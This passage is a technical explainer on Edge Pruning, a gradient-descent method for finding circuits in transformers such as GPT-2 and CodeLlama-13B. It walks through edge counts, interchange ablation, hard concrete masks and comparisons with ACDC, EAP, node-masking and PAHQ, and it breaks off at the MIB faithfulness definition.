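# Edge Pruning: finding transformer circuits by gradient descent

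## Transformer circuits as sets of edges, and how they were found before

Edge Pruning is a method for finding circuits in transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama and most other language models. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal connections that reproduces what the whole model does on one narrow task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for circuits hoping they will be small enough to understand, unlike the whole model. Adithya Bhaskar, Alexander Wettig, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen of Princeton University presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. They argued that the thorough automated methods of the time were too slow for large models and the fast ones too imprecise. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep by gradient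 descent, the same procedure used to train the network.

### The residual stream as a sum

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose heads move information between token positions, followed by an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components read from that total rather than directly from one another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing itself and is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

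So if component i computes a function fᵢ of what it reads, its output is

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Each term in the bracket is an edge: the term yⱼ is the edge j → i, the route by which component j affects component i directly. Edges can span the whole depth of the model, since the embedding is still one of the terms that the last layer reads. The components are the nodes, and nodes and edges together make up the model's computational graph.

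Researchers can choose how finely to divide a transformer into nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) split each attention head into four nodes in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Bhaskar and colleagues do the same. The query and key nodes determine which positions the head takes information from, the value node determines what it takes, and the output node writes the result to the stream. The query, key and value nodes each have their own incoming edges, so a circuit can keep the edge from an early head to a later head's query while dropping the edge from the same early head to the later head's value. Finer graphs can have a node for each neuron or token position, but they have many more edges.

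There are a lot of edges already. Take a model with L layers, numbered from 0, and H heads per layer. By the time layer l starts, the embedding and l complete layers have written to the stream, which makes u_l = 1 + l(H + 1) outputs to read. Each of the layer's 3H query, key and value nodes has an edge from every one of them. The MLP has those plus an edge from each head in its own layer, u_l + H in all. The model's final output reads everything. The total is

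Σ [3H·u_l + u_l + H] + 1 + L(H + 1), summing over l from 0 to L − 1.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, the attention heads in layer 0 take input only from the embedding, so together they have 36 incoming edges. The MLP in that layer has 13. In layer 11, the heads have 5,184 incoming edges and the MLP has 156. CodeLlama-13B, the largest model on which Bhaskar and colleagues ran their method, has 40 layers with 40 heads each.

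| | GPT-2 small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads per layer | 12, 12 | 40, 40 |
| Edges into queries, keys and values | 31,320 | 3,842,400 |
| Edges into MLPs | 1,014 | 33,620 |
| Edges into the final output | 157 | 1,641 |
| Total | 32,491 | 3,877,661 |

The GPT-2 total agrees with the one that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820 edges, which is 4,841 fewer than the total calculated here. Exactly 4,841 edges leave the embedding (121 into each of the 40 layers, plus one into the final output), so the listed figure probably omits them. Consistent with this, the method's repository, Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning For Circuit Discovery*, documents a setting that exempts embedding edges from removal. The difference is about 0.1%, too small to matter here. CodeLlama-13B has a little over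 three times as many layers and heads per layer as GPT-2 small, but 119 times as many edges.

### What it means to remove an edge

A circuit is a subset of the edges. To test whether it performs the task, one runs the model with all the other edges disabled, which requires deciding what value a disabled edge carries.

Zero is a poor replacement for a removed activation, though an obvious one, because nothing makes it a neutral value for the components downstream. Hanna and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that zeroing can push a model so far from its normal range that it breaks even when the removed part was unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also note that an activation carries many pieces of information at once, such as the language of the prompt, and that zeroing it destroys them all.

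Interchange ablation fills the gap with a value from a second, slightly different prompt. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The clean example might be "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". The corrupted example changes one word: "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". One first runs the model on the corrupted example and stores every node's output, written ỹⱼ. Then one runs it on the clean example, with this input at each node i:

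(sum of yⱼ over edges j → i in the circuit) + (sum of ỹⱼ over edges j → i outside it)

This is an ordinary clean run if the circuit contains every edge, and if it contains none, the model behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt. When the circuit contains only some of the edges, yⱼ is node j's output during this mixed run, so corruption that enters early can spread through edges that the circuit keeps.

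The advantage is that components only take values "that they would *actually realize*" (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods). Bhaskar and colleagues go further and write that the summed inputs stay in-distribution. That seems a little too strong, since a sum of clean and corrupted terms may be a state that no real prompt would produce. Such a sum still disturbs the model much less than zeros would.

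An edge that carries the same value on both prompts can be removed without affecting the output, however much the model relies on it. Whatever part of GPT-2 registers that a name should follow "gave a drink to" does the same thing on both prompts above, so it need not appear in the circuit. An IOI circuit is also specific to the corruption used to find it. Hanna and colleagues, for example, replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely instead of reversing the answer.

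A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before when all the edges outside the circuit are ablated. Bhaskar and colleagues measure this by the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities for the next token, p, and the circuit's, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, a circuit that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), and a circuit that gives them 0.5 each has a divergence of about 0.37.

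KL divergence is one of several measures in use, and they don't all measure the same thing. Mueller and colleagues separate two goals that are both often called "faithfulness": finding the parts that help the model do the task, and finding every part that affects its behaviour, including those that hurt performance. KL divergence fits the second goal. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely in IOI, and a circuit without them could beat the full model at the task while scoring worse on KL divergence.

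### The search problem

With these pieces in place, finding a circuit becomes an optimisation problem. Write G for the set of all edges, C for the circuit, x for a clean example and x̃ for its corrupted partner. The task is to choose the C that minimises

the average over pairs (x, x̃) of D_KL(p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃)), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c.

The left side of the constraint is the sparsity, the share of edges left out of the circuit, and c is the minimum sparsity the researcher sets. Without the constraint, the whole model would be the best circuit because it matches itself perfectly, but choosing it would not explain how the model works.

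Trying every subset of edges is infeasible, because GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 of them, a number with 9,781 digits. A circuit with 99% sparsity has at most 324 edges, but the number of ways to choose 324 edges still has nearly 800 digits. A valid circuit also may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) exhaustively searched the end of a small digit classifier, a piece with layers of only 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

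Researchers first searched for circuits by hand. After a long series of targeted interventions, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that explained how GPT-2 small performs IOI. Researchers usually started at the output, worked out which components fed it the relevant information, then did the same for each of those components.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

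Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, mechanises that procedure.

1. Start with all edges in the circuit, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and ablate it, along with every edge already removed.
3. Run the model on the examples and compute how much the KL divergence from the full model has risen because of this one removal.
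4. If the rise is below a threshold τ, discard the edge for good. Otherwise put it back. Then move on to the next edge.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The search is greedy and never reconsiders an edge it has discarded. The test in step 3 checks only the rise from the latest removal, so τ puts no useful limit on the total rise, which may be large after thousands of removals that each add very little.

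The larger trouble is time. Every edge needs its own run of the model over the examples, so a full pass takes some 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small and nearly 3.9 million for CodeLlama-13B, where each run is also far more expensive. (The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call the growth exponential in the nodes, which overstates it.)

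### EAP: estimating every edge at once

Syed and colleagues' own method, edge attribution patching (EAP), avoids the repeated runs by estimating each removal's effect from gradients. The underlying trick comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. Let L be some measure of the model's output, and xᵢ the summed input to node i. Removing the edge j → i changes xᵢ by ỹⱼ − yⱼ, and to first order the effect on L is

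ΔL ≈ (ỹⱼ − yⱼ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

The first factor is how far the input would move, and the second is how sensitive the output is to a small change in that input. A forward pass on the corrupted example gives all the ỹⱼ, and a forward pass on the clean one gives all the yⱼ. A single backward pass gives the gradients, because every edge into a node shares that node's gradient. EAP averages these scores over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

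KL divergence cannot serve as L here because it is at its minimum of 0 before any ablation, so every gradient is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific measures such as the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John".

The estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, so it can be far off for large changes. A toy case with two redundant edges shows another problem, which better estimates would not fix. Suppose edges A and B carry values a and b, each equal to 1 on the clean example and 0 on the corrupted one, and the node they feed yields a logit difference of 4 × min(1, a + b). With both edges in place, the logit difference is 4. Removing either edge alone leaves it at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0.

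Exact testing of each edge separately therefore gives A and B a score of 0. EAP does too, because the function is flat at a + b = 2. Any ranking by these scores puts both edges at the bottom, so pruning removes both and loses the entire behaviour. ACDC removes A but then keeps B, because removing B as well would lose the behaviour. The resulting circuit works, but it omits A, which contributes exactly as much as B, and only the order of testing determined which edge was kept.

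Heimersheim and Nanda describe this structure as an OR gate and give a real example from IOI, where backup heads take over when someone ablates the heads that normally copy the name. They note that the backup heads usually restore only part of the lost effect (they cite about 70%), so the original component keeps a weakened score, whereas in the toy case its score drops to zero. Weakened scores are still enough to scramble a ranking, and redundancy is common in neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that finding redundant causes may require a search over sets of components. Redundancy also affects greedy searches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits with ACDC and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. They attribute this to small differences in the input that change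 which dispensable edges ACDC keeps.

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several inputs blended between the corrupted and clean examples, whereas EAP uses only the gradient at the clean example. In the toy case, with their five steps and with a and b rising together from 0 to 1, each edge would score 1.6 in absolute value instead of 0. EAP-IG still scores each edge regardless of which other edges will be kept.

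### Learned masks over nodes

Researchers had used gradient descent to select parts of a model before Edge Pruning. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) studied what the language model BERT had learned about grammar. They attached a mask, a number between 0 and 1, to each weight or to larger groups of weights such as neurons. They trained the masks so that the remaining parts could do a task like part-of-speech tagging while as many masks as possible went to zero, and they set the masked-out parts to zero. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the technique to find circuits and compared it with ACDC. They put the masks on nodes such as attention heads and MLPs, used KL divergence as the training objective, and replaced masked-out activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros.

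Training all the masks together lets each one adjust to what the others have already removed, which separate scores cannot do. But a mask on a node is coarse, because a head that stays in the circuit keeps all of its connections. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs but 32,491 edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues put their masks on the edges.

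## Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Most of the Edge Pruning method comes from model compression. *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022) presented CoFi, which shrinks a language model by attaching masks to its layers, heads and neurons and training the masks until most reach 0. Bhaskar and colleagues moved the masks to the edges and changed what happens when a mask is 0.

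### Masks that blend two runs

The model's own weights stay frozen. Each edge j → i gets a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and node i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ( Σ [zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ] ), summing over every node j upstream of i, the embedding included.

A mask of 1 passes on the clean value, and a mask of 0 passes on the corrupted value, which is interchange ablation. A mask between 0 and 1 blends the two. If some entry of node j's output is 2 on the clean example and −1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.78 passes on 0.78 × 2 + 0.22 × (−1) = 1.34. In-between masks are used only in training, because gradient descent works by changing values in small steps.

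One training step goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted example and store every node's output ỹⱼ.
2. Run the full model on the clean example to get its next-token probabilities.
3. Run the masked model on the clean example to get the circuit's probabilities.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two, add a penalty for keeping too many edges, and move every mask a little in the direction that lowers the total.

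The gradient in step 4 has a familiar form. For a loss L and a summed input xᵢ,

∂L/∂zⱼᵢ = (yⱼ − ỹⱼ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

which is EAP's score with the sign reversed. EAP computes it once, with every edge in place. Edge Pruning computes it again at every step, with all the other masks wherever training has brought them, so an edge that looked useless at the start can gain a large gradient once its backup has gone. This also explains why KL divergence works as the loss here when it could not work for EAP: the masks are no longer all at 1, where every gradient is zero.

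### A separate input for every node

In an ordinary transformer, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which is a running sum of earlier outputs. With edge masks, two heads can have different masks for the same earlier MLP, and so can the query and the value of a single head, so each node needs its own sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store the outputs of all earlier nodes separately, so that each node can receive its own mix of them as input. They call this a disentangled residual stream, a design that Friedman, Wettig and Chen used in 2023 in *Learning Transformer Programs*.

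The list takes a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small, it holds 157 vectors per token (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs), while the ordinary stream holds one. With the paper's batches of 32 examples of 64 tokens, at four bytes per number, the list takes about 1 GB instead of 6 MB. The corrupted run needs a second list, and training also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. In CodeLlama-13B, the list has 1,641 vectors and each is longer, so it holds about 70 times as many numbers per token as in GPT-2 small.

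### Getting masks to exactly 0 or 1

A finished circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so training should leave as few masks as possible between 0 and 1. Edge Pruning uses the hard concrete distribution for this. Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced it in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) to remove weights from a network during training.

The method does not learn z directly. For each edge it learns a number log α, which can take any value, and at each step it draws a fresh z from it:

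u ~ Uniform(ε, 1 − ε)

s = σ( (1/β)·log(u/(1 − u)) + log α )

s̃ = s·(r − l) + l

z = min(1, max(0, s̃))

The first line draws a random number between 0 and 1 (ε is 10⁻⁶ and keeps the logarithm finite). The second turns it into noise, adds log α, and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The third stretches that range to run from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1. The last cuts off whatever sticks out at either end. At u = 0.5 the noise is zero, and the results are:

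| log α | s | s̃ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1 |

The stretching allows masks to be exactly 0 or 1. A sigmoid never quite reaches either, so without stretching, every "removed" edge would still carry a little of its clean value. Across thousands of edges, these small contributions could add up, and a circuit that worked in training could fail once the masks were rounded.

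The clipped parts of the curve are flat, so without noise, an edge whose mask is 0 would get no gradient and could never return if training had removed it by mistake. With noise, even at log α = −3, between 29% and 40% of draws (depending on β) give a mask above 0, and the gradient gets through on those steps. Louizos and colleagues show that the clipped curve becomes smooth again when averaged over many draws.

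Noise also pushes the masks away from intermediate values. In the toy case of two redundant edges, the logit difference is 4 × min(1, a + b). Fixed masks of 0.5 on both edges would give the full 4, so training could stop there, and rounding would then keep both edges or remove both. Random masks centred on 0.5 sum to less than 1 about half the time, which lowers the logit difference. A high log α on one edge and a low one on the other avoids most of these drops.

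The paper's value for β looks like a slip. Bhaskar and colleagues give 1/β = 2/3, whereas Louizos and colleagues set β itself to 2/3, which makes 1/β equal to 1.5. At log α = 0, about 34% of draws are exactly 0 or 1 with β = 2/3, but only about 5% are with 1/β = 2/3. The distribution is designed to put much of its weight on 0 and 1, so Bhaskar and colleagues probably meant β = 2/3. The table above is the same either way.

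### The pressure to remove edges

KL divergence alone gives no reason to drop an edge. The penalty in step 4 supplies one. Simply counting the edges would not work, since a count has no useful gradient, but the probability that a mask is above 0 changes smoothly with log α, and adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of edges. Write S for the resulting sparsity and t for a target. The penalty is

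λ₁·(t − S) + λ₂·(t − S)²

This is a Lagrangian term, a standard way to build a constraint into an optimisation. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty keeps getting steeper as long as the circuit has too many edges.

A fixed penalty per edge would be simpler, but Xia and colleagues found in their compression work that the same fixed penalty could produce models of drastically different sizes, depending on the learning rate and the schedule. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the linear term in Edge Pruning lets the sparsity overshoot the target, which keeps it from lagging by a constant gap throughout the run.

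The target fraction of edges to leave out rises linearly from 0 to its final value t, over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps for GPT-2, so the remaining masks have time to adjust as edges disappear. This final value can be greater than 1, although no circuit can leave out more than all of the edges. Runs tend to settle a little below t, and with t = 1.1 the gap can never shrink below 0.1, so the pressure to remove edges continues to the end.

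A target above 1 no longer specifies the circuit's size, which instead depends on the learning rates and the length of the run. Bhaskar and colleagues got circuits of different sizes by trying different targets. On one of their tiny test transformers, they found it easy to apply too little or too much pressure to remove edges until they lengthened the run to 6,000 steps.

### Masks on nodes as well

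Edge masks alone did not work well enough. In early experiments the runs got stuck at low sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each node a mask too, and multiplied the two:

effective mask of j → i = zⱼᵢ × zⱼ

When a node's mask reaches 0, the node loses all its outgoing edges at once, which for a head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small means 409 edges. Node masks can remove edges that the edge masks would have kept, but they can't restore edges that the edge masks have removed.

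Xia and colleagues had run into the same problem with heads and layers. Removing a layer's whole attention part means removing all 12 of its heads, but they found that this rarely happened when each head had only its own mask, especially at high sparsity. They fixed this by adding masks for whole layers.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the sparsity penalty covers the node masks. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the method as penalizing only edge masks, and their appendix presents a separate node penalty for CodeLlama-13B as a departure from that. But the same appendix lists node targets for GPT-2 (0.72 for IOI, and 0.68 and 0.69 for two other tasks) and a learning rate for the node multipliers, which would have no effect without a node penalty. Princeton NLP's GPT-2 scripts include a flag that turns on this penalty. The published GPT-2 runs probably used it, and the setting is worth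 checking before repeating them.

### Rounding

After training, some masks may still lie between 0 and 1. Bhaskar and colleagues round them to 0 or 1 with a threshold that depends on the average of all the masks, rather than a fixed 0.5. They treat this average as the share of edges to keep, so an average of 0.03 in GPT-2 small means a circuit of about 975 edges. A binary search then finds the threshold that keeps this many, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers who need an exact size can pick the threshold themselves.

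Because of rounding, the final circuit is never quite the one that was trained. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues identify this mismatch as a general weakness of hard concrete masks, which are random in training and fixed afterwards, and propose a noise-free version for compressing models. Bhaskar and colleagues measure Edge Pruning's faithfulness on the rounded circuits, so their results include any damage from rounding.

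### Pruning to explain a model

Xia and colleagues designed CoFi to make models faster. They trained the weights together with the masks, replaced the removed parts with zeros, and then trained the smaller model for another 20 epochs. On their benchmarks, they removed 95% of BERT's weights (excluding embeddings), made it more than ten times as fast, and kept over 90% of its accuracy.

Pruning with retraining would be a poor way to explain BERT, because the retrained weights may solve the task by a new route. That is fine for a product, but it makes the pruned model useless as evidence about the original. Edge Pruning therefore freezes the weights and replaces the removed edges with corrupted activations. It isn't meant to make the model faster, and running a circuit takes more computation than running the full model because it also requires the corrupted run. Removing whole layers would save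 the most time, but Edge Pruning removes single edges because this reveals the most about which component affects which.

In CoFi, Xia and colleagues trained the pruned model to resemble the original in its inner layers as well as its output. Edge Pruning compares only the outputs, so a node in the circuit may take values that it never takes in the full model, as long as the final probabilities match the full model's.

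Even with the model's weights frozen, pruning can find a circuit that performs the task differently from the full model. Choosing a thousand edges out of 32,491 is a way of fitting the data, and other researchers have found subnetworks that perform tasks inside networks with random weights. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, argue that using corrupted activations instead of zeros reduces this risk, because corrupted activations carry information that points to the wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain the parts that distinguish right from wrong. This seems reasonable, but it only concerns what pruning is likely to find and doesn't guarantee that the full model uses a given circuit.

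### What a run costs

These are the settings and costs that Bhaskar and colleagues reported in 2024:

| | GPT-2 small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Batch size | 32 | 1 |
| Steps while the target rises | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Edge target | up to 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Node target | 0.68–0.72 | 0.7 |
| Learning rate, masks | 0.8 (1 in one task) | 0.8 |
| Learning rate, λ | 0.8 (1 in one task) | 0.4 |
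| GPUs (80 GB each) | one A100 or H100 | 32 H100s |
| Time per run | about 45 minutes | about 35 hours |
| GPU-hours per run | about 0.75 | about 1,120 |

The number of steps barely depends on the number of edges, which is the main advantage over ACDC, which tests every edge separately. But each step takes much more compute as the number of edges grows. A CodeLlama run had 119 times as many edges as a GPT-2 run and took about 1,500 times the GPU time. To fit it in memory, Bhaskar and colleagues had to split the model across the GPUs, use 16-bit numbers, recompute many activations instead of storing them, and add 600 GB of CPU memory. They suggest running a fast method such as EAP first to save work, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does this.

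### The case for masking only nodes

Haider and colleagues argue that edge masks are poorly suited to large models, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and each node's output has to be kept separately in memory. They mask only nodes, covering whole attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single neurons at once. Each mask blends clean and corrupted values through a hard concrete distribution, much as in Edge Pruning, but every later component receives the same blend, so the ordinary residual stream is enough.

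On GPT-2, Haider and colleagues' method needed 6.3 GB of memory and 350 seconds, while Edge Pruning needed 33.4 GB and 2,756 seconds. The time comparison is less reliable than the memory comparison, because Haider and colleagues probably took the 2,756 seconds from Bhaskar and colleagues, who had published the same figure for an H100. Haider and colleagues ran their own experiments mainly on an A100, which is slower, so the real gap may be larger.

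The node method's savings on GPT-2 come from doing without the list of separate outputs and all the mixing. They can't come from having fewer masks, because the node method trains 55,465 to cover GPT-2's many neurons, while Edge Pruning has 32,491 edge masks and a small number of node masks. Shorter training doesn't explain the savings either, since the node method's IOI run works out at about 3,500 steps. Haider and colleagues also ran the method on Llama 3.1-8B, a model from 2024, with a single 40 GB GPU.

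The drawback of Haider and colleagues' node method, as they acknowledge, is that its circuits show which components matter but not which ones pass information to which others. The circuits also tend to match the full model less closely. Besides IOI, the comparison covers gendered pronouns (continuing "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he") and greater-than (ending "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year). Haider and colleagues counted every possible edge between the node method's surviving nodes as kept, which is the least favourable way to count.

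| Task | KL divergence, Edge Pruning | KL divergence, node masks | Edges removed, Edge Pruning | Edges removed, node masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.169 | 0.466 | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.070 | 0.337 | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| Greater-than | 0.044 | 0.048 | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Some of the difference in KL divergence may come from the training objective, because Haider and colleagues also reward a circuit for giving the right answer a much higher logit than the wrong one. On IOI, the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 5.0 for their circuit and 3.6 for the Edge Pruning circuit.

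The node masks find circuits with far fewer nodes than Edge Pruning does. Edge Pruning kept at least one edge attached to every MLP in all three tasks, while the node masks removed half to three quarters of the MLPs and kept only nine of 144 heads for greater-than. A reader who wants to know what each component does may prefer the node-mask circuits, even though they don't show how the components are connected.

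Pruning the edges among the surviving nodes afterwards can recover some of the wiring. When Haider and colleagues did this, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1% on IOI and from 95.2% to 98.8% on gendered pronouns. The second stage took an extra 1.3 GB of memory on IOI. The KL divergence barely changed, ending at 0.626 on IOI and 0.371 on gendered pronouns. Both circuits were still several times further from the full model than the ones Edge Pruning found, although the IOI circuit was also smaller than its Edge Pruning counterpart.

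## Are the circuits more faithful? Comparisons with ACDC and attribution methods

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using four tasks from earlier research. Two are versions of IOI, one with a single template for its sentences and a harder one with 30 templates. The other two are greater-than and gendered pronouns.

Earlier researchers had measured circuits on the same examples they used to find them, which can hide overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues tested them on separate examples. For 30-template IOI, each method had 200 examples to find a circuit and was tested on 36,084. Greater-than had 150 training and 12,240 test examples, gendered pronouns had 150 and 378, and single-template IOI had 50 of each. The split matters most for Edge Pruning, because it fits tens of thousands of masks to the training examples.

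The main measure was KL divergence from the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how well each circuit performed its task, using the logit difference for IOI and pronouns. For greater-than, they subtracted the probability of the wrong years from the probability of the right ones. A circuit could score well on this measure by always answering 99, so they added a stricter version that compares only the ten years on either side of the cutoff.

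On single-template IOI and gendered pronouns, Edge Pruning's circuits were about as faithful as those from ACDC and EAP at low sparsity and slightly more faithful at high sparsity. On 30-template IOI and greater-than, they were clearly more faithful, especially at high sparsity. They also performed better on all four tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that ACDC's one-at-a-time tests and EAP's linear estimates are good enough when there is only one template, or only "he" and "she" to choose between.

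In the main comparison, on 30-template IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% sparsity matched an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity in both faithfulness and task performance. The Edge Pruning circuit had about 390 edges and the ACDC circuit about 1,040, or 2.65 times as many.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the ACDC circuit was probably poor. In another of the paper's tests on the same task, ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92 at 96.6% sparsity. A circuit that gave each of the two names a 50% probability would score 0.69 (ln 2) if the full model were certain of the right one. Edge Pruning's KL divergence at the same sparsity was only 0.25, which is better evidence for the method.

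Edge Pruning's circuits also get worse when they are very small. Bhaskar and colleagues drew two that could fit on a page. The greater-than circuit has about 75 edges and a KL divergence of 0.40. The gendered-pronoun circuit has about 68 edges and 55% accuracy on a task with two plausible answers.

They also checked how well the circuits matched the components researchers had found by hand. Edge Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on IOI and slightly worse on greater-than. Bhaskar and colleagues give this comparison little weight, because the manual searches also ablated one component at a time and may have missed interactions.

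### Two programs with known circuits

Because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues also used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. One program, "xproportion", computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x's and compiles to two layers. The other, "reverse", reverses a list and compiles to three layers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

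This shows little more than that the method can work. There is no reason to expect a compiled program to contain the backup components that make circuits in trained models hard to find. Bhaskar and colleagues also set removed edges to zero here, following Conmy and colleagues, so they didn't test interchange ablation.

The settings needed tuning too. The edge target was 0.92 for "xproportion" but 1.02 for "reverse", which also had much lower learning rates for the masks. Researchers can easily see which settings work when they know the right circuit, but on GPT-2 they have to rely on measures like KL divergence.

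### More examples in the same time

Bhaskar and colleagues then gave each method more training examples from 30-template IOI. They ran every method on one H100 GPU and targeted circuits with about 96.6% sparsity.

| Examples | | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | KL divergence | 0.92 | 3.47 | 0.25 |
| | Seconds | 18,783 | 21 | 2,756 |
| 400 | KL divergence | 0.88 | 3.66 | 0.22 |
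| | Seconds | 40,759 | 43 | 2,931 |
| 100,000 | KL divergence | – | 3.78 | 0.20 |
| | Seconds | – | 12,260 | 3,042 |

ACDC already took over 11 hours with 400 examples, so running it on 100,000 was impractical. EAP was by far the fastest on the small sets, but more examples didn't improve its results. Averaging over more prompts makes its scores steadier, but doesn't correct the errors in a poor approximation.

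Edge Pruning took 46 minutes with 200 examples and 51 minutes with 100,000. The time hardly rises because the method always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. That is 96,000 examples in total, or 480 passes over the smaller set and slightly less than one pass over the larger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, objected to this comparison. Their method, PAHQ, speeds up ACDC by running most of the model at low numerical precision and keeping full precision only for the attention head under test. They argue that with a fixed number of steps, the flat runtime doesn't show how long Edge Pruning would need to converge on a larger dataset. They reran it on IOI with different numbers of steps:

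| Steps | KL, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.56 | 4.17 | 31–35 |
| 800 | 2.38 | 2.41 | 52–57 |
| 1,600 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 112–133 |
| 3,000 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 199–212 |

The objection is right that the flat runtime results from the setup. But Bhaskar and colleagues disclosed that they held the number of steps fixed, and that the runtime would grow linearly with more passes over the data. The rerun also gives no sign that a larger dataset needs more steps. After both 1,600 and 3,000 steps, the circuits trained on 100,000 examples were slightly more faithful than those trained on 200. The rerun does show that Edge Pruning needs a long run even for a small dataset.

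A bigger weakness of the scaling claim is that the extra examples barely helped. Using 500 times as many reduced the KL divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20 in the original experiment and from 0.23 to 0.19 in the rerun, so 200 examples are nearly enough for IOI. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that Edge Pruning suits complex or mixed tasks, where it may take many examples to specify the behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the 30 templates are all for the same task.

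Wang and colleagues also compared running time and memory. On an H20, a less powerful GPU than the H100, a full Edge Pruning run took about 3.5 hours and 33 GB of memory, while PAHQ took 22 minutes and 5 GB. They describe the performance as comparable, but PAHQ's KL divergence was 0.83, against 0.19 to 0.27 for Edge Pruning. Even Edge Pruning's 1,600-step runs, which took about two hours, were much more faithful than PAHQ. PAHQ is a reasonable choice for someone with a small GPU or less than an hour, since Edge Pruning's circuits were still very poor after 800 steps.

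### Against stronger attribution methods

EAP's KL divergence of about 3.5 is poor, but it may not be typical of attribution methods, because plain EAP was the only one Bhaskar and colleagues tested. They did not test EAP-IG, and cite the paper that introduced it as concurrent work. The comparison may also have put EAP at a disadvantage, because EAP can't use KL divergence to score edges, while Edge Pruning trains on that measure. However, Edge Pruning also did better on logit difference.

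Mueller and colleagues included EAP-IG in MIB, their 2025 benchmark. For a circuit C, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

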